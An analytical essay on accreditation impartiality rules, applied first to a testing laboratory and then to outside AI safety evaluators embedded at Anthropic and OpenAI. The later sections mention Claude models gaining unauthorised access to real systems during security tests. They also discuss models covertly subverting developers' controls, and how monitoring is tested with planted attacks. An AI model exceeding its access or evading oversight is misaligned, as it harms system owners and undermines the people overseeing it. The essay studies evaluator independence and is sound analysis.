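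Minutes may record only that the committee "discussed the expedite fee". An assessor who attends the meeting would see whether the consumer representative asked how often clients who pay the fee fail, and whether anyone answered. But managers would probably behave more carefully while being watched, and one meeting reveals little about the issues they kept off the agenda. Invitations to join the committee are easier to check afterwards. A2LA warns that a certification body could receive a finding if it stops seeking representatives for interests missing from its committee, and the body's correspondence would show whether it had stopped.

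### Answer 43.2 and the need for proof

If an assessor thinks the laboratory has missed or underestimated a risk, it is not obvious whose judgment should prevail. The laboratory knows its business better, but it also has an interest in recording few risks. In answer 43.2 of its published questions, European Accreditation addressed whether an accreditation body only checks that risk management exists or also judges its outcome, and whether it may declare certain relationships unacceptable in general.

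European Accreditation says the assessor should evaluate compliance with clause 4.1.4 and "should not judge the method" that the laboratory used. This answer follows one on the standard's general risk clause that the association's laboratory committee agreed in September 2020. An assessor therefore cannot raise a finding just because the kettle laboratory's register has no probability scores, or because it does not use the format that ILAC offers inspection bodies as a possible model. The assessor can still ask whether the laboratory has identified its risks.

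According to the answer, a finding should follow if the laboratory has not identified a risk, or has not properly assessed or reviewed it, "and there is a proof that it affects the impartiality". The condition about proof could apply only to risks that were not properly assessed or reviewed, but the comma before "and" suggests that it also covers unidentified risks.

It is less clear what the assessor has to prove. On a strict reading, the assessor needs a biased result, such as a pass for a kettle that failed on the laboratory's own data. On a looser reading, the assessor only has to prove that the relationship actually threatens the laboratory's judgement. For example, the accounts might show that six or seven jobs depend on the manufacturer, and an engineer might say that the owner asks to see the manufacturer's failed results before the laboratory reports them.

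The looser reading fits the standard better. Clause 4.1.4 is about risks, and a risk can exist before anything has gone wrong. If assessors had to wait for a biased result, the duty to identify risks in advance would add almost nothing, because they could already raise a finding under clause 4.1.3, which forbids the laboratory to let pressure compromise its impartiality. The answer also repeats the standard's point that relationships do not necessarily create a risk, so European Accreditation may have wanted only to stop assessors from treating every relationship as a risk. But "affects" is in the present tense, and a laboratory contesting a finding would point that out.

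The threshold applies to a fairly narrow set of cases, as a comparison with other rules shows.

| What the assessor finds | Basis for a finding | Proof of an effect on impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory has no analysis of its impartiality risks | ACCREDIA refuses this because the standard requires an analysis | Not needed |
| The laboratory did not update its analysis after a merger | ACCREDIA refuses this too | Not needed |
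| The register names a risk, but the laboratory cannot show what it did about it | Clause 4.1.5 | Not needed |
| The analysis leaves out one risk | Answer 43.2 | Needed |
| The analysis underrates one risk | Answer 43.2 | Needed |

This gives laboratories an incentive to leave risks to their impartiality unrecorded. If the kettle laboratory records its dependence on the manufacturer, it must demonstrate how it minimises the risk or receive a finding, but if it omits the dependence, the burden of proof falls on the assessor. European Accreditation presumably did not intend this. Few laboratories would omit a risk for this reason, but a consultant preparing one for its assessment might suggest it.

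Outright bans do not have this problem. ANAB's *Product Certification Accreditation Program*, a set of clarifications from ANSI's accreditation board, treats a link from a certification body's website to a consultancy as a clear breach of ISO/IEC 17065. An assessor can find the link by checking the website and does not have to show that it influenced a certificate. Assessors can therefore raise a finding against a certification body over a hyperlink more easily than against a laboratory that gets 55% of its revenue from one client.

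Accreditation bodies seem to differ in how much proof they demand. For the equivalent clause on certification bodies, ANAB reads "identify" as a proactive effort to find risks and "ongoing" as continuous activity. An assessor following that reading could raise a finding because the body had not looked for risks, regardless of what it had missed. ACCREDIA refuses accreditation to an in-house laboratory whose head reports to the production manager, without requiring evidence that a result ever changed. Its list declares some relationships unacceptable in general, which helps answer the part of the question that European Accreditation left open.

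A threshold is reasonable because anyone can imagine how a relationship might bias a result, and a laboratory of 12 people could spend its whole week refuting such ideas. Two assessors might also judge the same 55% differently, and a laboratory should not fail because it was assigned the more suspicious assessor. Requiring some evidence makes decisions more consistent and easier to defend on appeal. But evidence that a relationship is a serious threat would be enough for that, and assessors do not need to wait for a biased result.

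### Pressure that leaves no record

The strict reading causes the most trouble when nobody has said or written anything. The kettle laboratory's engineers know that the manufacturer renews its contract every March. The owner has never asked for a favour. When a reading is doubtful, an engineer waits a little longer for the temperature to settle, and the kettle passes. The engineer may believe that this was good technique. An assessor would find no email, no altered report and no second run in the instrument's memory.

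Proving bias would then require a pattern across many tests. Ten of the laboratory's results for this client come close to the limit each year. Suppose an unbiased engineer would fail half of them, and the laboratory's engineer fails three. One year's results are weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased engineer would fail three or fewer by chance about 17% of the time. If the same rate continues for three years, the engineer fails nine out of 30, and the probability that an unbiased engineer would fail so few drops to about 2%. By then the laboratory has issued 600 reports to this client.

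Even 2% would not settle the matter, because the assessor does not know that half is the right proportion; the manufacturer may make good kettles. The assessor could compare the close results of other clients, but a laboratory that earns 55% of its revenue from one client has fewer such results, and the other clients' kettles are different. The laboratory could dispute every step of the argument in good faith.

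Repeating the measurements elsewhere would give firmer evidence. ISO/IEC 17011 allows accreditation bodies to use measurement audits, in which a laboratory measures something whose value is already known. An assessor could adapt this technique by sending ten kettles that narrowly passed to another laboratory. If one kettle came out two degrees hotter, the difference might be within the measurement uncertainty. All ten would come out hotter by chance only about one time in 1,000. The cause could still be a disagreement between the two laboratories' thermometers, so the assessor would also need to send kettles from other clients. A gap that appeared only for the main client would be close to the proof that answer 43.2 requires. Retesting would cost far more than reading a register, though, and would be possible only if the laboratory had kept the kettles.

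Slow pressure is difficult to assess for another reason. If the manufacturer's share of revenue rises from 30% to 55% over five years, each annual review shows an increase of about five points and no incident, so managers have no obvious reason in any single year to rewrite the analysis. An assessor who looks only at the latest register sees a risk that the laboratory appears to have always managed. Comparing five years of accounts would prove growing dependence, which satisfies the looser reading of 43.2 but not the strict one.

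A body can keep records that make this kind of bias easier to detect. Cofrac recommends that inspection bodies track how many items each inspector refuses, what defects each one reports and how long each job takes. It also suggests a channel for raising concerns outside the chain of command. Its guide has applied since July 2020 and is compulsory in some fields, including electrical inspection. Cofrac defines a failure of integrity as deliberate deception, which excludes an engineer who is biased without knowing it, but the records would still show that the engineer refuses unusually few items.

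Removing a source of pressure can also help more than looking for proof that it affected a result. In France, a home's energy rating affects whether the owner can let it, and owners press surveyors for better ratings. Measures that Cofrac lists from 2025 include withholding the rating during the visit and sending it to the owner later. Surveyors then do not have to deliver a poor rating in person, and the measure does not require proof that doing so ever changed a rating.

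### How often assessors raise findings on impartiality

Cofrac has published the only clear rate of impartiality findings for inspection bodies. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17020:2012, on impartiality and independence, accounted for 5.02% of its findings against these bodies from 2021 to 2024, about one percentage point more than in 2019 and 2020. The clause ranked seventh of 21. Personnel accounted for 22.4% of findings and inspection methods for 21.1%.

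An average assessment produced about three findings, which implies roughly one finding on clause 4.1 for every six or seven assessments. The rate for impartiality as a whole is probably somewhat higher, because the 2012 edition put the rules on inspectors' pay and personal impartiality in the clause on personnel rather than clause 4.1. About a quarter of assessments produced no findings.

Evidence from elsewhere consists of rankings and examples. IAS's *Inspection Agency Accreditation Program Newsletter* (2025) covers inspection, and its newsletter for certification bodies gives three examples of frequent findings. For laboratories, the US accreditation body PJLA published a list of the top ten findings for 2023. *Typical findings from ISO/IEC 17025 Assessments* (Anastasopoulos, 2025), written by a PJLA manager, lists recurring problems. ANSI's *Top Forensic Lab Nonconformities and How to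 Avoid Them* reports 548 findings from 543 assessments of forensic laboratories.

| Source | Standard | Year | Findings on impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofrac | ISO/IEC 17020 | 2021–2024 | 5.02% of all findings |
| IAS | ISO/IEC 17020 | 2025 | Weak risk analysis is among the less frequent findings |
| IAS | ISO/IEC 17065 | 2025 | Two of the three examples of frequent findings |
| PJLA | ISO/IEC 17025 | 2023 | None in the top ten |
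| Anastasopoulos | ISO/IEC 17025 | 2025 | Poor understanding of clauses 4.1.4 and 4.1.5 is among the typical findings |
| ANSI | ISO/IEC 17025, forensic | 2025 | No item from clause 4.1 among the most cited |

The rate for laboratories and certification bodies is therefore unknown. Impartiality seems to come up more often with certification bodies, perhaps because ISO/IEC 17065 gives assessors more definite requirements to check. But IAS may have chosen its examples because they are instructive, and one newsletter is weak evidence for comparing standards.

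A low rate of findings is also hard to interpret. NATA's *Accreditation by the Numbers* (2025) says that very few findings may indicate strong compliance or "potential gaps in assessment rigour". Its figures, from 3,400 assessment activities in 2024, are not broken down by clause. For impartiality, the threshold in answer 43.2 adds a third explanation, because an assessor may suspect a problem but be unable to prove it.

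Closer scrutiny does seem to uncover more problems. For inspections connected with French energy-saving certificates, Cofrac imposed measures to strengthen independence and began assessing every body each year. These assessments produced many findings, several of them critical, and led to numerous suspensions and a few withdrawals. The field now has 37 accredited bodies. Cofrac does not separate the findings on independence from the rest, and the field may already have had unusual problems.

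Assessors also rely on the bodies they assess to report their own failures. ANAB requires forensic laboratories to disclose, within 30 days, any event that could substantially affect the integrity of their work. In 2025, breaches of this rule appeared on ANAB's list of the most common findings for the first time.

### Who pays the accreditation body

The laboratory pays the accreditation body, just as a manufacturer pays the laboratory. An accreditation body that raises too many findings could lose customers to a more lenient rival, so critics argue that the system has only moved the conflict of interest from the laboratory to the accreditation body.

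A committee that included an accreditation body drafted stricter rules for certifying hospitals' quality systems, covering the composition of audit teams and how many days they spend on an audit. One certification body said it would apply to another accreditation body if the rules became compulsory. European Accreditation discussed this threat and replied that an accreditation body cannot offer a normal and a stricter version of the same accreditation. It can agree with the interested parties on how to apply the requirements, but must then apply them that way to every certification body in the sector. This prevents a certification body from negotiating an easier version for itself, but the body can still move to another accreditation body.

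The accreditation body also has impartiality duties. ISO/IEC 17011 requires it to continuously identify and treat risks to its impartiality, to involve interested parties with balanced representation, and to refuse accreditation if it cannot reduce an unacceptable risk. It may not sell consultancy or carry out the activities it accredits. These duties resemble those in the standards it enforces, so they share some of their weaknesses, including heavy reliance on self-analysis.

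The accreditation body's finances are often a better protection. Cofrac carries out about 3,500 assessments a year (Cofrac, 2026). If each brought in a similar fee, a customer with one assessment a year would supply about 0.03% of its assessment income, whereas the kettle manufacturer supplies 55% of the laboratory's income. An accreditation body of this size can afford to lose almost any single customer. Losing a large testing group with dozens of accreditations would do more financial harm, as would a reputation for severity that drove away many small customers.

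European Union law removes most competition between accreditation bodies. Regulation 765/2008 requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body, which must operate as a not-for-profit and may not compete with those of other member states. Laboratories and certification bodies normally have to apply in the country where they are established. A certification body that dislikes its assessor's findings therefore has few other accreditation bodies to apply to, although a group with companies in several countries may still have some choice.

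The United States has no such rule, and A2LA, ANAB, IAS and PJLA all accredit laboratories there. According to Anastasopoulos, Perry Johnson founded PJLA as a private individual in 1999, and it later added a non-profit arm. IAS is a non-profit. Non-profit status stops owners from taking out the surplus, but a non-profit body still has to pay salaries and may want to grow. In Europe, the ban on competition probably does more to protect impartiality than the ban on profit. But it also means that a laboratory that receives an unfair finding can't turn to another accreditation body and depends on the appeals process.

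A lenient accreditation body also risks failing its peer evaluation and losing its place in the mutual recognition arrangement. Peer evaluators should notice if it skips visits or ignores obvious breaches, but they are less likely to catch a problem at the kettle laboratory. If the assessor suspected that the 55% was influencing results but found no proof and raised no finding, the decision on file would follow answer 43.2, and European peers would judge it by the same answer.

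## METR staff inside Anthropic, tested against the inspection standard

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. ISO wrote its type A rules for inspectors of things like lifts, but the rules cover ties that also matter here, such as who owns the evaluator, who directs it and what other involvement it has with the things it evaluates.

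### Access, money and publication

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR's team therefore sees the information and publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto these reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The six METR employees also have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) describes their access to internal systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team.

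Anthropic likens the six to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits their location, but it fits their authority less well. A bank examiner works for a public body with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove the examiner, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) made this objection a month earlier, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just committed the company to the idea for the first time.

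Anthropic does not pay METR. METR is funded by donations, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. It accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the developers' models, for evaluations, research and engineering. In the public summary of its policy, METR commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. The summary gives no rule on when staff must step aside, so an assessor would start with the full policy.

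Anthropic has already used its right to redact, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. A right to redact anything non-public seems wider than the "narrow" redactions of the announcement, but the work began on 12 August, so the wider right may come from an earlier agreement.

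Such redactions would not count against METR under the inspection standard, which requires more confidentiality by default. Its confidentiality clause, as reproduced by NATA, requires an inspection body to tell the client in advance what it intends to make public, and to treat everything else as confidential unless the client publishes it or the two have agreed otherwise. That suits a lift inspector whose client needs the report, but METR's reports are meant for people outside Anthropic, who have to take the missing evidence on trust.

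### Measuring a model and judging a risk report

Some of METR's work resembles testing. In the acceleration assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Because the result is a number with a stated uncertainty, ISO/IEC 17025, which has no independence types, would fit this work.

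Reviewing a developer's risk report is closer to inspection, because the reviewer has to judge whether the report's conclusions are sound. But the 2026 inspection standard defines an item as something to which specified requirements apply, and nobody has settled what those requirements are for a risk report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that others could cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

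Existing documents contain some candidates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight numbered claims about the company's models in its section on misalignment (pursuing goals that people did not intend). Anthropic's safety policy also sets capability thresholds.

| Possible requirement | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports each claim | "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" | Nobody has defined "very unlikely" or how much evidence is enough |
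| The model is below a capability threshold | Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research | Anthropic sets the threshold and can change it |
| The developer operates the safeguards it describes | Monitoring of how staff use models internally | A safeguard can run as described and still fail |

The August 2026 report lists updated thresholds for both automated research and biological and chemical weapons, so Anthropic changed its own requirements between reports. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a kettle manufacturer cannot raise the legal temperature limit for its handles. An inspection scheme would at least have to specify which version applies and record what changed.

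Numerical limits would make some of these requirements much easier to inspect. Suppose a scheme required Anthropic's monitoring to miss fewer than one in 20 planted attacks. If an evaluator planted 59 and the monitoring caught them all, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that it met the requirement. For a limit of one in 1,000, the monitoring would have to catch about 3,000 planted attacks without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the planted ones, and a capable model might think of others.

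ISO also allows inspectors to use professional judgement to assess conformity with general requirements, which is closer to what METR does now. In its review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) assessed the rigour of Anthropic's analysis and the adequacy of its information. A scheme could turn both into requirements. A separate standard for bodies that verify claims, ISO/IEC 17029, may suit a risk report better, but verifiers would still need an agreed way to tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

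### Annex A.1, item by item

If such a scheme existed and METR applied for accreditation as an inspection body, an assessor would have to decide whether METR qualified as type A.

| Subject in A.1 | METR's position | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the parties | No payment from Anthropic; a small contract with a regulator | Pass |
| Ownership | A nonprofit with no shareholders | Pass |
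| Boards | No common owner who could appoint directors | Pass, after a check on the directors' other roles |
| Line management | METR employees in Anthropic's offices | Pass if only METR directs their work |
| Contractual control | No veto over reports, but a right to redact | Depends on the full agreement |
| Involvement with the item or competing items | Evaluates models, uses them and advises on safety practices | Depends on what the item is |

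The regulator is the European AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under EU law and pays METR for technical assistance. NATA says a type A body must be independent of regulators, among other parties. An ordinary contract for advice should not compromise that independence, but a contract that the office could cancel because it disliked an assessment might.

METR's ban on donations from frontier developers' employees goes further than A.1 on ownership, because donating to METR does not give the donor a stake in it. As METR states it, the ban does not cover donations from outside investors in Anthropic. Such a donor might prefer a reassuring report, and an assessor would want to know whether any single donor gives enough to influence METR's decisions.

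METR's six staff can work in Anthropic's building without creating a common line of management between the two organisations. They may have to follow Anthropic's security rules, just as a visiting lift inspector follows a site's safety rules. METR would fail the requirement if an Anthropic manager appraised the six staff's performance or chose which questions they investigated.

#### What the contract would have to settle

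The contract matters most because A.1 d) depends on whether a developer can influence the outcome, even if it never does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared five days after the October announcement, but METR had engaged the reviewers before it, under its older terms. Those terms gave Anthropic the right to veto publication and redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its feedback.

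An assessor could still have refused METR type A status on those terms. Anthropic could not dictate the reviewers' conclusion, but the reviewers knew as they wrote it that Anthropic could stop anyone else from reading it. Removing that veto was therefore an important improvement.

An assessor judging the new terms would need to know who selects the six and whether Anthropic can have one of them removed. If the company could cancel one person's access without giving a reason, it could in effect replace an inspector it disliked. The assessor would also need to know on what grounds and with how much notice the whole arrangement can be ended, and who decides when Anthropic and METR disagree about whether a redaction is narrow. METR (2026) lists relationships with developers as information covered by its confidentiality policy, so the public may never see all of these terms, though an accreditation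 body would normally ask for the contract.

#### Use, design and advice

METR's involvement with the inspected item could be a bigger problem than its staff working in Anthropic's offices. If the item is a Claude model, A.1 b) forbids its "use", and METR uses developers' models for its own research and engineering. Read literally, the rule would exclude almost every competent AI evaluator, since people who never use these models would be poor judges of them. A sensible assessor would probably accept this use, just as they would accept a lift inspector using the lift in their own office.

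If the item is the risk report, METR risks helping to write what it later reviews. In May 2026 METR criticised a survey of Anthropic staff that the company had used as evidence, and recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more precise answer options. It also published an updated review reflecting changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Telling Anthropic that its sample is too small explains a finding, but proposing how to reword the questions is closer to design, and METR might then have to judge the results of a survey it had helped to improve.

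The inspected item could also be Anthropic's compliance with its safety policy. METR prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. That work is probably too general to count as designing Anthropic's policy. But METR might find it easier to conclude that Anthropic applied the approach badly than that the approach does not work.

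METR would probably meet the type A requirements on ownership, boards and line management. It would become type non-A if Anthropic could block its conclusions or choose its inspectors, or if METR designed the safeguards it assessed or developed a competing model. The change of category would alert readers, but the type non-A rules would do little to limit Anthropic's influence, as with the inspection firm partly owned by a lift maker.

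### Anthropic's own evaluators

Anthropic's risk assessment team sees about as much as METR's six staff members, but it cannot be type A, because A.1 c) excludes any body whose legal entity designs the items it inspects. It could be type non-A if Anthropic separated responsibility for evaluating models from that for training them, and if nobody evaluated a model they had worked on. Its members would still depend on Anthropic for their salaries, promotions and any shares. If a bad result delays a model by three months, an Anthropic employee with shares may lose money, while a METR employee's salary does not change.

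Outside review can also uncover problems when nobody suspects bias. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic reported three such incidents in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

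Anthropic had already disclosed three incidents, so it had little reason to hide a fourth. Its first search was incomplete, and having to hand over the records exposed the gap. The episode also shows a weakness of outside review, because METR would have received whatever Anthropic's staff assembled. For its review of Anthropic's first risk report in 2025, METR got its non-public evidence from the company's existing documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. People with employee-like access can look for records that nobody thought to give them.

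How much METR's staff can examine depends on how many of them there are. According to Bot Mutiny, the acceleration assessment took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks and included some 15 interviews. That is about 28 weeks of work for one person, so METR must still have relied on Anthropic's employees to point out what was important.

### Pressures that the type does not register

A type A certificate would show readers that Anthropic does not own or direct METR, but some of the strongest pressures on METR involve neither.

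| Pressure | How it could bias an assessment | Must the risk analysis cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can end the access | METR softens a verdict that might cost it its place | Yes |
| METR wants early access to the next model | Staff save their objections for the most serious problems | Yes |
| Staff have friends at Anthropic | They accept explanations that they would question from a stranger | Yes, because clause 4.1.3 includes relationships of personnel |
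| Staff may want to work for Anthropic later | They avoid offending a future employer | Yes once talks begin; less clear before then |
| Both organisations hold similar beliefs about AI risk | They overlook the same possibilities | Not clearly, because a belief is not a relationship |

#### Dependence on access

METR depends on access much as the kettle laboratory depends on fees, but it has fewer ways to replace it. The laboratory could find other manufacturers or buy kettles in a shop, whereas only Anthropic can show METR its unreleased models and internal records. METR's *Updates* lists ten assessments of particular companies' models, methods or safety systems from October 2025 to early November 2026, of which seven concern Anthropic and three concern OpenAI. If Anthropic ended the relationship, METR would keep its donations but lose the subject of most of these assessments.

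Losing access to frontier developers could also eventually reduce METR's income, because donors may prefer to fund evaluators that developers let in.

Anthropic is also under pressure to maintain METR's access, because it has publicly promised that access and presents it as evidence of accountability. If it expelled METR a week after a damaging report, journalists and regulators would notice, and the company might look worse than the report had made it look. A slow loss of cooperation would be easier to hide. Employees could take longer to answer questions, or stop mentioning documents that METR did not know to ask for. METR could record response times and refused requests so that an assessor could compare them before and after a critical report.

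The same analysis should cover the tools that Anthropic supplies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the free tokens it received for the acceleration assessment mostly to analyse data. If it used Claude for this, the model helped analyse evidence about its own developer. The 2026 standard requires an inspection body to ensure that any AI it uses in inspections is suitable. METR could check this by repeating part of the analysis with a model from another developer.

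#### Friends, future employers and shared beliefs

METR has disclosed, in a passage quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR staff would probably have to recuse themselves under the rules for accountants, which normally treat living with or dating someone at the audited company as a conflict. Disclosure helps readers, but it does not stop an evaluator from trusting a friend. METR could keep people with close ties off the relevant assessments, though in a small field this might exclude some of the most knowledgeable staff.

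Later employment at Anthropic is harder to deal with because staff don't have to declare that they hope to work there. The six are attractive recruits because they are learning how Anthropic's systems work. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, which weakens the financial reason to leave, although a nonprofit cannot offer shares that might rise greatly in value. ISO's waiting periods would not help because they apply to people who move from a client to the body that assesses it. METR would need its own rule, for example that anyone who discusses a job with Anthropic immediately stops assessing it.

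Shared beliefs could bias an assessment in either direction. METR's stated mission is based on the premise that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, and Anthropic's leaders also take this danger seriously. An evaluator who holds that view might examine Anthropic more strictly than someone who thinks the risk is fanciful, but might also consider Anthropic more responsible than its rivals and hesitate to damage it. Clause 4.1.3 requires a body to monitor its activities and relationships, so an assessor could not easily raise a finding about a belief. METR could still ask a reviewer with different views to look for assumptions that neither it nor Anthropic has examined.

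Under clause 4.1.4 of the 2026 edition, listing these pressures would not be enough if they still compromised METR's judgement. METR can keep friends from working together and restrict discussions about jobs on its own, but it needs Anthropic's agreement to secure its access.

### Critical reviews as evidence of impartiality

METR's conduct is some evidence that these pressures have not silenced it. Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

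The METR reviewers also saw some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR published this criticism while Anthropic still had the right to veto the review, which reflects well on both.

The earlier review, from May, followed a similar pattern. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR also published its original review beside the updated version and told readers to refer to the original, so Anthropic's later corrections did not hide the first criticism.

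In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk had been low, but this time it added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This criticism is more awkward than a complaint about survey design because it concerns one of the few requirements that a model can definitely pass or fail.

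In all three reviews, however, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. An evaluator that never gives way to pressure could have written these reviews, but so could one that criticises evidence freely but gives way when its verdict might stop a release. The reviews therefore don't help a reader tell which kind of evaluator METR is. They are evidence against the claim that METR simply flatters Anthropic, but few critics make that claim.

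A better test would be a case in which METR concluded that the risk was high while Anthropic had a valuable model ready to release. Even then, a firm verdict would reflect the particular people involved and the terms they worked under. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their independence is weak evidence of how someone will judge Anthropic after sharing its offices for a year.

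Outsiders also cannot easily check whether METR leans towards Anthropic in close cases. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the acceleration assessment had several plausible interpretations. A biased evaluator would have the most freedom in interpreting that kind of evidence.

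## OpenAI's four outside evaluators: ownership, sales and publication terms compared

METR is also one of four evaluators that OpenAI has agreed to let work inside the company. The agreements appear in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. The other three have quite different owners and businesses. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

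Each evaluator has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

### Four scopes

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that is about 104 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR spent on its acceleration assessment at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims the team will assess: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

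These claims are closer to the "specified requirements" of an inspection than anything in Anthropic's risk report, but they are still hard to verify. If a search of 3,000 random sessions of internal use found no attempts, it would rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, which still allows 1,000 attempts in a million sessions. Sample size limits the tests of Anthropic's monitoring with planted attacks in the same way.

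METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements give them much less, according to researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships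 over time.

Limited access mostly affects how much an evaluator can find out, but it also gives the developer some influence over the result. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can request more access as it goes and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

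### Owners, customers and the type A test

If the four evaluators applied for accreditation as inspection bodies under the 2026 standard, an assessor would first examine who owns them and what they sell.

| Evaluator | Legal form and money | Products and services | Published safeguard | Type A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit; donations, none from AI companies | Evaluations and research | No donations from frontier developers' employees | Plausible, if its contract gives OpenAI no control |
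| Transluce | Nonprofit; no payment from OpenAI for the pilot | Docent, a tool for analysing AI agents | Independence and transparency policy | Plausible, if OpenAI can reject staff only on narrow grounds |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation; venture investors and some philanthropy | Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents; tests of developers' monitors | Directors with a mandate to put the mission first | Undecidable for training; doubtful for monitoring |
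| Goodfire | Venture-backed company; investors include Anthropic | A platform for designing, debugging and monitoring models | Conflict disclosures under OpenAI's protocols | Doubtful |

Transluce has no shareholders. It has sought donations on the funding platform Manifund, where its appeal, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, argues that society cannot let developers "grade their own homework". OpenAI pays for the pilot's computing and provides equipment and workspace, which should not concern an assessor much.

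OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's embedded staff is a bigger problem. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is harmless enough. But if it could also reject likely critics, Transluce could not qualify as type A. Transluce could help readers judge this by publishing how many people it proposed and how many OpenAI rejected.

Transluce and OpenAI also plan a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be negotiating the terms of that assessment while it writes its first report. Clause 4.1 would require Transluce to treat this as a threat to impartiality, although Annex A has no rule against it.

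Apollo began as a nonprofit project, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an early grant. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose, which it expected would help it serve a growing market. To protect its mission, it reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders, and it will reserve a second when the board grows to six. Other directors hold two-thirds of the seats in both cases.

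Apollo's type cannot be decided for work on training because of its investors. An assessor would have to check whether any investor both owns part of a company that designs models and could influence an inspection. Juniper Ventures, at least, needs checking because it holds shares in both Apollo and Goodfire, and Goodfire invites organisations to work with it on custom frontier models in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Juniper was only one of ten named investors in Apollo's funding round, so it probably cannot influence Apollo's findings. Still, two of OpenAI's four evaluators share an investor, and readers should know that when those two agree.

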